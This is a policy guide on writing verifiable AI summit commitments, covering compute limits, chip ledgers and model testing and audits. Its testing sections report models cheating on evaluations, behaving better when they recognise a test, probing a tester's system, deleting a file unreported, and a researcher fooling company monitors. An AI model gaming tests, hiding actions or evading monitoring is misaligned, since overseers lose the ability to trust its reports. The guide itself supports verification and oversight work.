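A more ambitious promise would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, in a data center with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer might get 40% of their full speed.

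**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations**

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. This data center would pass that threshold in about three days. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the international ceilings that researchers have proposed. These differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ operations, which the data center would reach in seven hours, to 10²⁷, which would take it more than nine months.

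An inspector can confirm most of the numbers in the calculation, using the ledger for the number of chips, the manufacturer's published figures for their speed, and electricity records for roughly how long they ran. The 40% is harder to confirm, because outsiders can't yet reliably work out the true figure from power use. An owner who claimed 20% would report half as much computation. A drafter could avoid this dispute by assuming full speed, because these chips can't exceed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, whatever their owner claims. Another option is to limit chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they run. This limit is cruder, but an inspector could check it with little more than the ledger and an electricity meter.

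The text must also define a single training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis in which a developer disguises one run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 separate runs of 10²². A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. A sound definition would count all the computation that contributed to a model, including any used for other models whose answers helped train it.

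### Checking what the chips did

Shavit proposed one of the first detailed systems for this in 2023. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It computes a hash, a short code that identifies that copy, and stores the hash where the chip's owner can't change it. The owner also keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

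Inspectors later collect hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the chip's owner has to produce a transcript that leads to the saved copy. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would re-run only selected parts. Forging a transcript should be difficult, because the false version would have to produce exactly the same numbers through a different computation.

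Large runs are the easiest to catch because they leave traces on more chips. If an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly spent 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations on a forbidden model, the run would need at least 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total, even spread over a year. By Shavit's formula, inspecting 60 random chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching it. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the same chance would take about 24,000 inspections.

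Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming there were 10 million chips. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, so Shavit's plan would now need roughly twice as many inspectors as he estimated.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in the design. Re-running a segment doesn't give exactly the same result each time, and there was no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The table shows how far the main methods had come by 2026. The ratings are Ansari's, except the one for network taps, which comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

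| Method | What it could show | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | That declared chips are present | Usable now | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how hard a site is working | Usable now for rough estimates | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Untested against owners who disguise their work |
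| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Not yet built for this purpose | Analysis of the data is an unsolved problem |
| Re-running saved training records | That a model came from the declared training | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research | An owner might tamper with them |

In cooperative tests, software that classifies workloads has been about 95% accurate. A program that misjudged 5% of innocent jobs would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000, and inspectors would have to follow up on each one.

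Baker and colleagues are more optimistic than the table suggests. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three based on hardware and three on people, and find a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until researchers make much more progress. The methods based on people are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees.

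A network tap is a device outside the chip that copies the data passing between machines, so inspectors can add one to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic even when the two sides have no processor they both trust. Someone still has to work out from the recording whether the computation broke a rule.

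Timing is a bigger problem for a summit. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chipmakers began today, the counters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so a promise made in Geneva in June 2027 can't depend on them.

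A promise to keep chips switched off would be much easier to verify than a promise to limit what they compute. Inspectors can see that a site has no power without learning anything about its owner's models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort when monitoring can't settle whether a site is complying.

### Nobody can prove a deletion

A country that ships out 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has 50 kilograms less, but a developer that hands over a model's weights still has them unless it deletes its own copy. Even then, it can't prove that it has no other copies, and employees, contractors or thieves may have some too. Shavit acknowledged that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer hardware.

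AI summits can't produce a result like the last train that carried uranium out of Ukraine. Inspectors could watch an engineer erase a model's weights from one disk without learning whether other disks hold copies. IAEA inspectors had a chance of finding any uranium left behind, but copies of weights are harder to find because they can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Drafters can ask a company to promise to stop offering a model to the public, which any customer can check. They can also ask it to limit who has access to the weights and let an auditor examine the logs. This makes a leak less likely but proves nothing about copies made earlier. Chips are the one part of the system that a country can actually remove, so a promise to dismantle or ship out a stated number of them would resemble the nuclear pledges quite closely.

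### A limit that loses its meaning

A given amount of computing power provides more AI capability every year, whereas a kilogram of HEU is as useful to a bomb maker today as it was in 2010. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year.

That figure measures the price of running a model, not the computation used to train it. Some of the fall also reflects cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies in which the yearly fall ranges from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The exact rate for training hardly matters to a drafter, because even a slow fall makes a fixed limit too loose within a few years. If the computation needed to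 train a model of a given ability fell only threefold a year, then after three years a ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ when the leaders signed.

Lowering the ceiling on a schedule makes it harder to police. A thousand chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days and need only about 1 megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of any agreement to fail.

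Shavit defended a ceiling differently, arguing that society most needs time to adjust to the newest abilities, which will probably still come from the largest runs. On this view a ceiling is worth having even if it only delays a capability. The delay might be short. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer chip trail the leading models by a year or less. But small models often learn from larger ones, so holding back the largest might slow the small ones too. It would be reasonable to make a compute ceiling temporary, with a review date, and to combine it with tests of what models can do.

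### Hidden sites and trade secrets

A ledger of declared chips is of limited use if a country has many undeclared ones. Epoch AI has located the data centers that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million could remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for four data centers like the one in the example.

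Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out. Spreading them across many sites may become easier. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and nobody knows whether the method can scale to match them.

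Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, hidden sites can't easily grow, and their existing chips will age. A cheater with a small secret site would also be tempted to use larger, monitored sites, which have most of the computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing the training on monitored clusters for signs of forbidden work. Neither measure would find a site that is already well hidden and stays small, so a drafter should state the smallest violation that inspectors are expected to catch.

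Companies will object that inspectors, who might work for a rival government, could steal their valuable weights, training data and methods. Shavit's design reduces this risk because inspectors take away hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the model. Any re-running would happen on neutral computers that both sides trust. Owners could also remove the storage drives and send individual chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data center. These precautions work well for a ledger, which needs only serial numbers and signed replies, but are much less proven for checking what the chips computed.

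Iran objected that an enemy could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The same objection applies to a list of data centers, although satellites can already see the biggest ones. Countries that import chips may also fear that location checks will become a way for the United States to shut the chips down remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown. It would be simpler for a summit to promise only inspection and leave remote shutdown out of the text.

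### A sample promise

Governments could sign something like this in Geneva:

> By June 30, 2028, each signatory will give the inspectorate the owner, site and serial number of every listed AI chip in its territory. The declaration will leave unexplained no more than 1% of the chips that sellers report delivering there since January 1, 2024, or 10,000 chips, whichever is fewer. Every six months, at 48 hours' notice, inspectors will power on and identify a random sample of chips large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a gap of that size. After each inspection, they will publish the number of chips declared, tested and missing in each country.

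The change is that an outside body learns where the chips are. The sellers' records provide the baseline, and the permitted gap defines the end state. An annex would have to define "listed" chips precisely, since a vague definition would let a country leave out any it liked. The 2024 cutoff leaves out older chips, which are slower and often harder to trace. The limit of 10,000 is roughly the size below which satellites start to miss data centers.

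The dates are fixed, and the testing would take few inspectors. A country with 5 million chips would need about 1,500 tests every six months. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so three could do the work, not counting travel time between sites.

The question of who can check has the weakest answer. The inspectorate doesn't exist yet, and the public would see only totals. Sellers would also have to report deliveries by country, which will be difficult when chips pass through longer chains of resellers. Smuggled chips would at least appear as a gap in the figures for the country they left.

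A signatory could undo the promise by refusing to admit inspectors, as Iran has. Its figures would then be missing from the next report, so the refusal would be public within six months. How much credit the summit deserved would depend on what each country was already doing. For example, if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, American rules may produce part of the ledger even without the summit.

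A complete ledger of chips would reduce danger indirectly, by making smuggling harder and giving any later limit on training a firm starting point. It would not restrict what anyone does with a declared chip, so a country could account for every chip and still use them all to train a model that nobody tests.

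## How to write an AI deliverable about testing and auditing models

A chip ledger shows where the computing power is, but somebody still has to test the models that developers train with it. A company can easily keep a promise to allow testing without anyone learning much. For example, it could lend a tester an old model for an afternoon, choose the questions itself and keep the answers private.

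### What to settle before the test

Drafters can prevent most of this by settling the following points in the text.

| Point to settle | What can go wrong if the text leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Which model | The company submits one model and releases another. |
| Which safeguards | The model refuses to answer, so testers don't learn what it knows. Or the company changes the safeguards after the test. |
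| What access | Testers can only send prompts, so they miss problems that appear in the model's reasoning or the company's records. |
| Which tests, and how to score them | The company picks tests it expects to pass, or counts answers the model got by cheating. |
| How much effort | Testers give up long before a determined attacker would. |
| Who publishes | The company releases the good results and holds back the bad ones. |
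| What follows from a bad result | The company decides what to do after it has seen the result. |

A model's name isn't enough to identify what was tested. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A hash of the weights, a code that changes if anyone alters a single number, is more precise. The tester computes it for the model under test and again for the model customers use. The second step requires access to the company's servers, so the public can't do it. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to save money, also alter the hash, and the tester then has to compare the two models' answers statistically.

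The hash can't be used to identify the safeguards. When outside companies tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one widely used index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The index's publisher counted the older model's answers as Fable's. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible, but if a promise mentions only "the score", it's unclear which method applies. Safeguards can also change quickly. Two days after the release, Anthropic added a note to its *System Card* (2026) saying that the original text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

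Scoring rules matter even more when models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest warning against cheating greatly reduced it, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

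The British AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews its published ability tests by hand. In its cheating study, with 475 runs per model, the highest rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, Constantin reports. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that couldn't be solved because staff had set it up wrongly. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, and this set off a security alert.

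Whether testers break a model's safeguards can depend solely on how much effort they put in. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts were independent, a tester who made ten would find nothing three times out of four, while one who made a hundred would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Against the most resistant model, whose safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts, even a hundred attempts would usually all fail. A promise should therefore state the number of attempts, the time and the tools that testers get.

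The last two points in the table depend on each other. Existing government agreements don't oblige companies to act on a bad result. If drafters add a severe consequence, a company that tests itself has a strong reason to find a good result, as Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said of its old pause commitment. A severe consequence therefore needs an outside tester who can publish without the company's permission.

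### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. By the same arithmetic as for the chips, a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through all 300 runs without a failure. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

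| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Failures that could still occur in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure rate just under 1% may be acceptable for rude answers but is far too high for useful help with a biological weapon. Testers cannot do enough ordinary runs to test for rare and terrible failures within practical limits, so they have to look deliberately for the conditions that cause them.

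The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one scenario 300 times mostly shows how the model handles that scenario. If the model fails once in 300 runs, the tester can only say the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

### When a model recognizes the test

None of this arithmetic helps if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, since uranium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss it as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in emissions tests.

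Some of the most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in November 2026 by a researcher who writes as peralice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

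A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of five. However, the experiment took only a couple of days, the result comes from one honeypot, and real tests are rarely so obvious. peralice calls the findings very tentative. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as often as another recent Claude model. The new model may have become better at spotting artificial traps without becoming much more honest.

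Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that the problem is growing. Its researchers examined the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that, in 43% of the transcripts, the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reported little about how those choices changed. That information matters because a model that becomes more careful during tests presents a different problem from one that becomes more helpful.

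Researchers can measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity linked to that recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that suppressing test recognition in a later model made it cooperate more with people trying to misuse it but had little effect on its tendency to deceive or seek power.

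Models can also misjudge what a test is for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. The model tried to work out what the testers wanted but was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples, according to the news site Forkast.

A model that recognizes a test can look more capable, as well as safer, than it is. Anthropic disclosed in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) that the model had recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

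A drafter can't eliminate this problem but can require testers to report it. Testers could run each scenario with and without a notice that it is a test, and publish both failure rates. They could also base scenarios on records of real use, which would make the scenarios harder to distinguish from real use. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is less informative, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

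### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest existing example of outside checking. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Separately, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the company would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes.

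METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies could not veto the report, although METR had needed their approval for reports in some earlier work. Each company still decided which of its private information METR could publish, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew.

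METR was unusually open about the pressure this created. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These compromises probably made the pilot possible, but a summit shouldn't copy them. A public promise could require METR to name any company that withdraws and to report how much each company redacted.

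The pilot's best feature is that it assessed companies over a fixed period rather than one model at its launch. Most model tests happen around a release, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before then. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Repeating the exercise would provide a baseline for measuring change if METR asked the companies for the same information each time.

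### Gray Swan's public scores

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026. It tests models that others can already use, so it can cover companies that would never agree to an audit. The tracker has 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the questions private, as Scale AI does, but publishes all the results.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios and has been run on 20 models.

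| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The score is averaged across scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%.

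The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often. A promise to "reduce cheating" should therefore specify the test and what happens when the testers replace old scenarios, since a company's cheating rate could fall only because the new ones are easier.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and might not want to embarrass those customers. Publishing every result makes favoritism harder, but outsiders can't rerun the tests without the private questions. A summit could pay a second organization to repeat a sample of the tests.

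### Auditing a safety framework

A test measures what a model does, whereas an audit can show whether the company followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to argue that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the institute's main proposal.

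Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for biological risk and to have a safety committee approve the release. An auditor would collect the test logs, the release checklist and the committee's records, and check that the approval came after the tests. The auditor would then rerun a sample of the tests to see whether the company reported them accurately, and interview staff to learn how the committee really made its decision. Finally, the auditor would confirm that customers were using the model that the committee had approved.

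The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not change the conclusions. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Records like these could help settle disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could see whether OpenAI had interpreted its rule that way before the release or only afterwards.

How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

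| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts sent to the model, and the company's own statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeated tests, decision records and staff interviews | Secret models or training runs, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
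| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident hardware records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's pilot falls roughly between the two, since it used private information and internal models but let the companies withdraw quietly.

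AAL-4 is meant for agreements in which each side would assume the other might cheat, such as one between the United States and China. The paper suggests it could be ready by late 2027 with heavy investment, but calls the date uncertain. That seems optimistic, because AAL-4 relies on secure hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure counters won't be widespread until the 2030s. AAL-2 would be a realistic level for a Geneva promise.

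The promise should also specify the level of audit. The six companies that must hire auditors by the end of December 2026 have not agreed on a level, so they could meet the deadline with either a three-week review or a three-year engagement. A rule for when findings expire would help too, because a company can replace a model soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

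### Audits against weak standards

An audit doesn't prove much if the standard is low. An honest auditor would have had to report that xAI met its own honesty threshold when it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time in the test. The company could then advertise a clean audit, which might leave the public worse informed than no audit would.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Under their proposal, auditors would also compare each company with the law and the industry's best practices, so xAI couldn't pass just by following its own rule. They also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. It would use standards approved by the government and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting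 the new job.

Another reply is that even an audit against a weak standard can expose false claims. If a company promises little and an auditor confirms that it keeps that promise, insurers and customers at least know what they are getting. This works only if the auditor prints the standard next to the verdict, so that readers can see how weak it is if, for example, it allows the model to lie in up to half of a test.

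These replies answer only part of the objection. Best practice doesn't help much if the whole industry is careless, and the oversight body doesn't exist yet. A summit could set a few minimum requirements and leave the auditors to judge the rest.

### A promise for Geneva

Companies could sign something like this in June 2027:

> Each signatory will let METR test its most capable model, including any it uses only internally, by September 30, 2027, and again by September 30, 2028. METR will choose the model from a complete list and confirm by hash that it is the one in use. METR will run 3,000 different private scenarios, each with and without a notice that the scenario is a test. By December 31 of each year, METR will publish the cheating rates, the access it had and what the company withheld, without needing the company's approval. A signatory whose 2028 model cheats in more than 20 scenarios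 without the notice will not offer that model to the public until it passes a retest on new scenarios.

A test of 3,000 scenarios can support a cheating rate below 1% with 95% confidence only if the model cheats in no more than 20 of them. An annex would define cheating and specify the safeguards in place and the time allowed for each scenario.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Outsiders learn how often each company's best model cheats, and companies with high rates must reduce them. |
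| From what baseline to what end state? | From the 2027 rate to less than 1%. |
| By when? | September 30, 2028, with results by December 31. |
| Who can check, and with what access? | METR, using the models and the company's list. The public sees the rates but not the scenarios. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes. A company can refuse the second test or release a worse model in 2029. The missing result would at least be public. |
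| Did the summit cause it? | The 2027 results help, and so would tests of companies that didn't sign. |
| Does it reduce the danger? | Partly. Agents that cheat less are safer to rely on, but cheating is only one danger. |

The promise depends on METR agreeing to do the work, which governments or foundations should fund, not the companies. The promise also depends on the list being complete. An auditor at AAL-2 can't rule out a secret model, though the chip ledger might reveal computing power the company hasn't explained. A model may recognize a test even if no one tells it, so a rate below 1% in the scenarios wouldn't guarantee a rate that low in real use.

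Some companies would find the promise much easier to keep than others. OpenAI's best model already scores below 1% on Gray Swan's test, so OpenAI might have little to change, while xAI would probably have a lot of work to do. The 2027 results would show how much each company had to improve.

The promise also has no consequence for a model that a company uses only internally, which is where METR looked for rogue deployments. Companies would resist a rule that stopped them from using their own models, but they might accept a duty to tell their government when a model fails the test. Drafters who worry more about biological weapons than about cheating could change the scenarios and keep most of the wording, but they would need a limit well below 1%.
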